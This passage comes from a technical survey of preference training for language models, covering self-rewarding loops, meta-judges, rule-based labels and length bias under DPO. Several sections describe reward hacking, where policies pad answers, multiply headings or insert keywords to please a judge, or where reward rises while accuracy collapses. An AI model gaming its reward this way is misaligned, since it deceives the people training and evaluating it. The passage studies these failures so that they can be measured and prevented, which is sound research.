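The opposing argument is that the loop takes in nothing new from outside, while the judge's errors go into its own training data. Random errors do less damage than consistent ones. If the judge mislabels a fifth of all pairs at random, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards give the better answer an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. The policy still learns to prefer the better answer, but less strongly than it would with perfect labels. If the judge instead always favours a confident tone, the policy learns to sound confident, and the same policy then grades the next round. Outside judges also make consistent errors, but a model that judges itself is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. If it has learned something false, it may both write the falsehood and mark it as correct.

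There is good evidence that selecting among a model's own answers can improve the model. Yuan and colleagues' policy got better at open-ended questions, at least as judged by GPT-4 and by the researchers themselves. Adding only the good answers to the training data, without rejected ones for contrast, didn't help.

The evidence that the judge improves along with the policy is much weaker. Training on the seed data's judging examples raised the agreement of Yuan and colleagues' judge with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs, and the loop then raised it to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. The seed data therefore contributed over four times as much as the loop, and with only 541 evaluation examples, some of the loop's 3-point gain may be due to chance. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that reran the loop on the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, found no lasting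 gain. Its self-rewarding judge agreed with human rankings 63.2% of the time before the loop and 61.5% after four rounds.

If a model is bad at recognising wrong answers, its own errors can also dominate its training. In one experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model's approval rate for its own GSM8K answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

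The standard loop contains no training aimed at judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds some by giving the model a third role, in which it compares two of its own judgments of the same answer. A judgment here is a written justification with a score, and the paper calls the model in its new role a meta-judge. Each round works like this:

1. The policy writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times. The average scores determine the usual preference pair of answers.
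2. From each set of seven, the researchers take the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain.
3. The meta-judge compares that answer's judgments two at a time, in both orders, and picks the more accurate one according to the five-point prompt.
4. A fit of the Bradley–Terry type turns these verdicts into a strength for each judgment. Wins from the position that the meta-judge tends to favour count for less.
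5. The strongest judgment becomes the chosen one and the weakest the rejected one, which gives a preference pair of judgments.

DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding without the judgment pairs reached 35.5%. Both versions favored shorter answers when scores were close, so length control alone doesn't explain the difference.

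It is less clear that better judging caused the difference. The researchers trained on judgment pairs only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had become badly biased. When two judgments gave different scores, it picked the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. When the scores were equal, it picked the judgment listed first 48% of the time before training and 88% after one round. The judge learned from these verdicts to give higher scores. After two rounds, its average had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

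The judge's agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.6% after the second round and fell to 63.0% after the fourth, almost exactly its level before the loop. The paper suggests it fell because the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. Agreement with GPT-4 held up better, but on pairs selected from each judge's own rankings, the version with judgment training ended at 64.5%, compared with 64.4% for the version without it.

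Most of the advantage in win rate appeared in the fourth round, two rounds after the judgment training stopped. After three rounds, the two versions were only 0.6 points apart. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of questions, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with margins of error of about 2 points each. Judgment training may well have helped the policy, but these results are weak evidence that it did so by producing a better judge.

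In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) avoided the meta-judge by constructing pairs in which they knew the better answer in advance. They had a language model write a normal answer to a prompt, then alter the prompt slightly and write a good answer to the altered version. The second answer may be just as polished, but it answers the wrong question. The judge being trained then wrote up to 15 judgments of each pair, and the researchers kept one with the right verdict, or dropped the pair if there was none. As long as the constructed answer really is worse, the judge's errors can't easily become training targets. Each round restarted from the original model instead of the model trained in the previous round.

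Five rounds of training raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known winners, from 75.4% to 88.3%. The first round added 8.5 points, and the last two together added less than 1. Agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed, rising from 77.8% to 78.9%. Learning to spot a polished answer to the wrong question helps a judge, but it may do little when both answers address the right question and are reasonable. Wang and colleagues trained only the judge, so their results don't show how well a policy would do if it were trained on that judge's verdicts.

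### Two reward signals inside one model

After DPO, developers can use a model to score an answer in two ways, by prompting it for a verdict or by computing the answer's implicit reward. If self-rewarding were working as intended, the two should usually agree. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Mistral-7B and found that the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, which is what random guessing would produce.

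The disagreement was nearly as common on pairs the model had just trained on, even though DPO trains the implicit reward to match the labels on those pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the new judge was contradicting the old judge, which had supplied the labels. This change might mean that the judge had improved, but they also found that prompted verdicts from Mistral-7B were right on only about 50% of RewardBench's pairs, and those from the instruction-tuned version on about 60%.

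Their remedy trains the prompted verdict and the implicit reward to agree. A penalty pulls the two towards each other whenever one is confident, and DPO uses only pairs on which both rank the same answer higher. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. It was 10.7% with ordinary self-rewarding and 15.9% when the policy was trained on verdicts from Skywork, a strong external reward model.

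Filtering by agreement helped because the labels were more accurate when the two signals matched. But it can't remove errors the signals share, and two signals from one network probably share many. Among other changes, the method's judge compared two answers under several versions of the prompt instead of grading them separately, and the labels changed as the model learned. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without the agreement penalty, the win rate was 22.7%, and without the filter it was 22.4%. The penalty and the filter therefore each added about 2 points in that round, far less than the method's total lead over ordinary self-rewarding.

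### Judging one step at a time

The claim that judging is easier than producing is doubtful for mathematics, where checking a long solution may be nearly as hard as finding one. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it graded whole solutions and 0.88 when it chose between two possible next steps.

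The loop relies on this easier task. The policy writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them two at a time. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest become a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If every candidate wins equally often, the search goes back a step. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of steps instead of pairs of full answers.

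The starting models were Qwen2.5-Math with 7 and 72 billion parameters. After three rounds, the larger model's average accuracy over six mathematics tests had risen from 55.9% to 60.6%. Grading whole solutions instead lowered its average from 57.1% to 55.8%. However, about four fifths of the larger model's improvement came from eight more correct answers, three on the AIME 2024 competition, which has 30 problems, and five on AMC 2023, which has 40. The average gives these tests the same weight as GSM8K and MATH, which are much larger and where the gains were about 1 point each. The smaller model improved by a more convincing 3.8 points on MATH.

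Training on judging examples raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the right step from 73.4% to 95.6%. Its accuracy was still 95.6% after all three rounds, so the loop did not improve the judge. The seed data also relied on stronger supervision than the word "self-rewarding" suggests. OpenAI's o1 divided the example solutions into steps and wrote the judgments, and a reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for individual steps, helped select the judging examples. The loop shows that a policy can learn from a judge that is already accurate, but not how a model could become such a judge by itself.

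### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, claim the first rigorous guarantees for the repeated loop. Their model differs from the experiments in one crucial respect, which is that the self-reward isn't a prompted verdict. It is the log-probability that the policy already gives the answer:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ rounds. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with $\pi_t$ as the reference model, gives

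$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

An ideal round therefore has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. The most likely answers become more likely and the rest become less likely. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one answer starts at 40% and two others at 30% each, the first rises to 47% after one round, 61% after two and 83% after three, whether or not it is correct.

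The main theorem bounds how often the policy remains unsure of its favourite answer. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the policy's most likely answer to prompt $x$ after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that answer's probability is still no more than $1-\delta$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right).$$

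Here $\kappa_0$ measures the starting model's uncertainty. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. The second term in the brackets contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the initial uncertainty matters less with each round. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail badly when $\kappa_0$ is large, so they argue for repeating the process.

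The theorem depends on three main assumptions. The model class must contain the best policy for the penalised objective. The policy must give its favourite answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt in every round. That answer's log-probability must also exceed the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$. The requirement on $c$ makes the bound nearly useless for long answers. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 7 in 10 billion. With $c$ that small, and ignoring the constants, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until each round has more than a billion pairs. The assumption fits one-word answers and final numbers much better.

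Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. In the ideal version, the starting model's uncertainty stops mattering, but its most likely answer stays the most likely even when it is wrong, because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Sharpening should still help on questions where the model's most likely answer is usually right, as it may be for many reasoning tasks. It is unclear whether the theorem applies to prompted self-judging, because the implicit reward, which is closely related to log-probability, disagreed with the prompted judge about half the time in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

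### How many rounds help

The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are as follows, counting only rounds of DPO after the seed training. Yuan and colleagues' figures are raw win rates, and the others are length-controlled.

| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | – | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no judge training | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
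| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same with judge training | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B, ordinary self-rewarding | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct, ordinary self-rewarding | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – |

The Llama-3 runs kept improving for three or four rounds, while both Mistral runs peaked after one. But Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, as its answers nearly doubled in length. This at least partly answers Yuan and colleagues' question about reward hacking, and it makes their own raw win rates harder to trust. Llama-3 may have improved for longer because of its length control, a better starting judge or some other difference between the experiments.

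The gains also fade because the policy's answers become too similar to provide useful contrasts. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tracked the pairs through four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers, and found that the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. When two answers are nearly identical, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other almost cancel out, so DPO has little effect.

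One method restores the contrast between chosen and rejected answers by taking them from different stages of training. The rejected answer usually comes from the original model. For the chosen answer, the method first trains a temporary policy one round ahead, then uses that policy's best answer if the current policy scores it above its own. Two rounds of this take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds, and they produced a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7% for the standard loop. Because the method changes both answers in each pair, the result doesn't prove that the shrinking gap between them limited the standard loop.

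In a newer test, *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. When the reference model was a weighted blend of the earlier policies, the win rate kept rising and reached 38.8% in the third round. The starting point can matter too. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that two persona traits did not grow stronger over repeated DPO when each cycle restarted from the initial model, though whether a judge's errors would behave the same way is untested.

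For ordinary self-rewarding, the published results support one to three rounds, with a new quality check after each that doesn't rely on the model's own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, a model trained on its own evaluations long past its best point, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

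## Length and other simple rules as the judge

The simplest judge is a rule that a few lines of code can apply, such as "the longest answer wins". Of the four candidates from the earlier example, C is the longest at 420 words and D is the shortest at 90, so C becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. The language-model judge picked the same pair. Its mean grades rank all four candidates in the same order as their lengths (C, A, B, D), so both judges would choose the same answer from any pair drawn from them.

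A developer who wanted thorough answers and one who wanted long answers would therefore train the policy on the same pairs here. The dataset distinguishes the two aims only if it also includes pairs on which they conflict, such as a long, rambling answer that lost to a short, correct one. People and language-model judges produce some of those pairs, but a length rule never does.

### What a rule rewards once training pursues it

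Among the answers a policy ordinarily writes, the longer ones may well be better because they cover more of the question. Training with a length rule as the judge pushes the policy to write even longer answers. It can lengthen an answer with useful detail, but it can also repeat a point in other words, turn a sentence into a list, or add caveats that would apply to anything. A length rule gives the same credit per word for all of these, and most of them are easier to produce than useful detail.

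In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how much DPO would change a model's output when a simple formatting rule decided which answer was preferred. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model already averaged 5.9 headings before training, more than either answer. Afterwards it averaged 81.1, and nearly every word had become a heading. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead gave an average of 4.4. Imitation moved the model towards the number in the examples, whereas DPO taught it to prefer more headings, and the pairs set no upper limit.

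Other simple rules can be gamed too. A keyword rule, which favours the answer containing certain words, encourages the policy to insert them even where they don't belong. A similarity rule favours the answer that shares more words with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa", then "The president is not Cyril Ramaphosa" scores almost perfectly, and far better than a correct answer in different words. The policy can't copy the reference answer because it doesn't see it, but it can learn the phrases that reference answers usually contain.

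### A reward that measured only length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of RLHF's apparent success was due to longer answers. They used LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, and three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs of dialogue replies. For each set, they trained a reward model, then trained a policy against it with PPO.

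They also trained a policy on a reward that depended only on the number of tokens in the answer $y$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is 1 when the answer has the target length $L$ and falls evenly as the answer gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, so a WebGPT answer of either 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. Unlike a rule that always favors the longest answer, this one stops rewarding extra length at the target, which the researchers picked by hand to avoid overlong answers.

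For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, with no extra training. On 500 held-out prompts, simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared each method's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
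| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so this test shows no clear difference between the length reward and the learned reward on any of the three datasets.

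Extra length wasn't enough by itself. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length reward averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler probably moves the policy far from the reference model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The lower win rates without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation. But the unpenalised RLCD policy also overshot its target length by more than a third, so unstable training may have contributed to its lower win rate.

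The researchers then measured how much of the increase in learned reward remained when answers were of equal length. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, calculated the rise in average reward within each group, and averaged those rises, weighted by group size. The gain at equal length was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the starting model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack share is probably high because the starting answers were already near the length limit.

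Some of the longer answers were padded. One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training against the learned reward, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it added discomfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, then concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". Another question was which of four mixtures a magnet could separate. The short answer was wrong: it chose paper cups and plastic cups. The long answer correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph about the other options. Because length and quality can rise together, we can't tell from a win rate alone which one the reward model favoured.

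### What the reward models had learned

The policy trained on the learned reward did not beat the one trained on a token count. This suggests that the reward model added little beyond length, that the annotators couldn't recognise the quality it added, or both.

The reward models captured some information besides length. The next table shows how often each one picked the right answer on held-out pairs, then the correlation between its score and answer length among eight answers to the same prompt. The first row shows how often picking the longest answer matched the labels.

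| Judge | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Trained with added mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On RLCD, the standard reward model was 17 points more accurate than the length rule, yet the policy trained against it did no better than the one trained on length. This is probably because the reward models' most confident judgments followed length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence on each training pair and found that the preferred answer was usually the longer one when the models were most confidently right, and the shorter one when they were confidently wrong. On most other pairs, the models scored both answers about the same. PPO optimizes for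 high scores, so it will tend to reinforce whatever the reward model scores most strongly, even if a subtler signal would be right more often.

The evaluation was weak too. The simulated annotators may have favoured longer answers, although the poor results for the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD suggest that this preference doesn't fully explain the results. A developer who saw only the 58% win rate on WebGPT would have concluded that the reward model worked, without knowing that a token count could do nearly as well.

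Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the dependence on length. Some changed only the reinforcement learning, by strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length directly, rescaling rewards, or skipping overlong answers in updates. The length penalty and the skipping each stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Where training worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and none of the changes beat standard PPO. The most successful was rescaling on WebGPT, which cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy.

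Changing the reward model's data did more. The researchers balanced the pairs by discarding some until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. On Stack, a policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. Upvotes evidently reflected something besides length that the model could learn. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, it hardly reduced the correlation with length, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

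Another method added pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different question. The resulting policy's win rate against the standard policy was 58% on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. Training only on pairs for which the reward model had low confidence did not improve the win rate on any of the three datasets. DPO, which does not use a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three.

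These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and annotators of early 2023, so they don't measure how much a current reward model improves on a length rule. Developers can still use the rule as a baseline, since it takes little compute. Length isn't the shortcut for every goal. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, it scored longer answers slightly lower. Training a language model against that reward model didn't lengthen its answers, although they eventually became odd in other ways.

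### Labelling by the size of the model

A crude rule can also work surprisingly well. In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues always labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. They took 264,806 prompts from Tülu 3's preference data and generated the chosen answers with Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and the rejected ones with Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They then used DPO to train Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs.

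The model's average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference pairs produced 63.0, but those pairs required answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Generating the answers with the small models took about 6% as much computation. The model that wrote the chosen answers averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, barely above the trained model's starting score.

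Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the same pairs. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9. GPT-4o may share some biases with the rule, but these are unlikely to explain the result because most of the benchmarks check answers against known solutions. Length doesn't easily explain it either, since chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777. The rejected average may be higher because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the token limit. A few such answers could raise that average a lot, so the typical chosen answer may still have been longer than the typical rejected one.

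The gap in quality between the two models that wrote each pair of answers mattered more than the quality of either model. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and used GPT-4o to grade the models' answers from 1 to 5. The trained policy's score rose with the gap in average grades until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than it was before training. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both, which may have taught the policy to avoid good behaviour.

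To explain how two weak models can improve a stronger one, Geng and colleagues analysed a simplified problem with yes-or-no questions. Each model is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one, $\theta^*$. If $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse, preference training moves the student on average along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

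This difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ whenever $\theta_c is the more accurate of the two, even if both are poor. Mistakes that the teachers share cancel out. The others remain, but with many dimensions they rarely align with the student's mistakes. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

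But the improvement in this example is tiny. With typical teachers and no sampling noise, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because most of the difference between the teachers consists of their separate mistakes. The theory shows that training on the pairs can improve the student, but it doesn't explain gains as large as 6 points. It also gives another reason to stop training early.

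The size rule fails when the larger model isn't better. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the smaller model, meaning that cleverly written prompts more often get it to ignore its safety training. It scored 57.6 on average for resisting such prompts, while the smaller model scored 71.1. Training the policy to prefer the larger model's answers lowered the policy's score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's pairs also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share may explain much of the drop. The study tested only a few starting models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and only in English.

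### Later use of the size rule, and a challenge

For the size-labelled pairs described earlier, Olmo 3's developers followed Geng and colleagues, using Qwen3 32B for the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. For the last turn of some multi-turn conversations, they used GPT-4o for the chosen answers and GPT-3.5 for the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* reports that the larger models wrote longer answers, so a policy trained on this data could match many of the size labels just by writing more.

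Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found the rule much less reliable in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with a dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a language-model judge had ranked answers from many models. They then made versions with the same prompts, each using answers from a single pair of models, labelled by model size. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the size-labelled versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other starting models also did worse with the size labels than with the original data.

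They attribute this to habits that identify the author of an answer. Suppose the larger model uses a feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature, guessing when it didn't help, could pick the chosen answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 90% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points, bullet points alone give the right label 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that figure. Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B's answer was the longer one in 81% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. In the original data, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. For mathematics problems, they also trained a classifier on formatting, excluding length. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83%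 of the time for one pair of models and every time for another.

Mixing answers from more models should make such habits less informative. When nine models wrote the answers and benchmark scores decided which of them won, three of four policies improved more than they had with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All of them still gained less than they had from the original data.

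It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Geng and colleagues trained larger policies in their main tests and got their best results with two models close in size, while Curci and colleagues paired some models that differed in size by a factor of fifty. The original dataset also differed from the single-pair versions in both its authors and its labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the size rule. For now, it is probably safest to mix size-labeled pairs with judged pairs, as in Olmo 3.

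### Labelling by the prompt

A developer can also create a quality difference with a single model. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each request twice, once with a short note calling for a harmless response and once with a note calling for a harmful one. They automatically labeled the answer to the harmless version as the chosen one. The two notes differed in as few words as possible, to keep unrelated differences out of the answers. The chosen answer only had to be less harmful than the other.

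They trained a reward model on these pairs from contrasting prompts and used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against it. For comparison, they trained another policy on pairs sampled from one ordinary prompt and labelled by a language-model judge. When LLaMA-7B wrote and judged the answers, GPT-4 preferred the contrasting-prompt policy 85% of the time for both harmlessness and helpfulness. When LLaMA-30B supplied the data, this fell to 60% for harmlessness and 48% for helpfulness. Human raters also strongly preferred the contrasting-prompt policy when the data came from the smaller model, but saw little difference when it came from the larger one.

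Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting answers but had the judge relabel them, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the answers. With LLaMA-7B as judge, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original prompt-based labels 86% of the time for both harmlessness and helpfulness. With LLaMA-30B, the figures were 55% for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and 36% for story outlines. Labelling by prompt is therefore most useful when the available judge is weak. Even then, the labels were unreliable. The reward model trained on LLaMA-7B's contrasting answers matched human choices on harmlessness 52.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for its judge-labelled counterpart.

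### What makes a rule safe to train on

A policy can raise its score on length, headings or keywords without writing a better answer, because these are all properties of the text. Labels based on an answer's origin, such as whether a larger model wrote it or which prompt produced it, are harder to game because changing the wording doesn't change the origin.

The protection is only partial, because the policy or reward model trained on the labels receives only the text and can still pick up superficial habits. The labels in the RLCD pairs come from the prompts, yet Singhal and colleagues' reward model learned to favour length from those pairs, and a length-based reward matched the learned one on them.

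A rule also has to track quality in answers unlike those in the dataset. Length may track quality reasonably well from 60 to 100 tokens but not from 400 to 800. The reward with a target length did no obvious harm, perhaps because it stopped favoring extra words while the answers were still fairly ordinary. The risk is greater over repeated rounds of training, because "the longest answer wins" would favor even longer answers in each one.

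When labels are based on origin, developers likewise need to know whether the larger model, or the one with the better prompt, is better at the task. Geng and colleagues' 80.5% agreement is an average over many kinds of prompt. These could include a small category, such as jailbreaks, in which the rule is wrong more often than right, so developers should check the agreement separately for each kind of task.

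## Answers that grow longer, and corrections for length

If a judge even slightly prefers longer answers, that is enough to make a policy verbose, because DPO amplifies the preference and further rounds of training amplify it again.

### From a slight bias to steady growth

Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, but a judge's scores still have a correlation of 0.2 with length, and each preference pair consists of the best-scoring and worst-scoring of four candidates. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, the chosen answer scores on average 2.06 standard deviations higher than the rejected one and is about 0.41 standard deviations longer. For answers that average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, that is about 25 words, and the chosen answer is the longer one in about 62% of pairs.

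A developer who read a few dozen of these pairs might not notice anything wrong. But the difference in length doesn't cancel out over a large dataset as an accidental difference would, and, as with the section headings, DPO sets no upper limit on it. If the trained policy now averages 250 words, the next round's candidates are spread around 250, the judge again tends to score the longer ones higher, and the answers grow again. The KL penalty limits growth in each round but not in total, because each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model.

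This is probably why answers more than doubled in length in Yuan and colleagues' original self-rewarding experiment. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after the first round of DPO (up 42%) and to 2,552 after the second (up another 64%). Some of the extra text may have been useful, since their judging prompt rewards comprehensive answers.

A bias towards short answers can grow in the same way. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes training a model to write more colloquially, using a judge that tended to prefer short answers. The chosen answer was the shorter one in 68% of the pairs on which the verdicts agreed. In one attempt, DPO cut the average answer from 237 characters to 75. Answers still shrank when the two answers in each pair differed in length by no more than 30 characters, because colloquial writing tends to be brief.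 Also training the model to imitate the chosen answers, with a small weight, worked better and kept the average at 156 characters.

### Twice as long as the training data

Answers can grow much longer even after a single round of training on human labels. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer, but the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them far outside the range of lengths in the training data. A lower $\beta$ made the answers even longer.

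Most of the lengthening happened early. On the dialogue data, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a training pass. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge the policy a price $\alpha$ for every token. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the KL-penalised objective, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and repeat the derivation of DPO. The loss for one pair becomes

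$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right).$$

Training can't change the last term, because the lengths of the two answers are fixed, so its plus sign doesn't reward length. When the chosen answer is longer, the term makes the loss small from the start, so the pair has little influence, and a pair whose chosen answer is shorter has more.

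In the earlier example, C has 420 words and D has 90. If we count each word as a token and set $\alpha = 0.01$, the term is 3.3, and the initial weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.04. If A (180 words) were chosen over D instead, the weight would be 0.29. If A were chosen over C, it would be 0.92.

With this loss, answers stayed much closer to the starting model's length. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer between policies whose answers were about equally long. A policy with a low $\beta$ and a length penalty had a win rate almost 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than an ordinary DPO policy with a high $\beta$. However, Rafailov and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments that the penalty doesn't stop over-optimisation.

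Park and colleagues also looked for the source of the growth. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on answers the trained policy wrote. A developer who checked for length bias only on held-out pairs would have missed it.

### A reward that adds up over tokens

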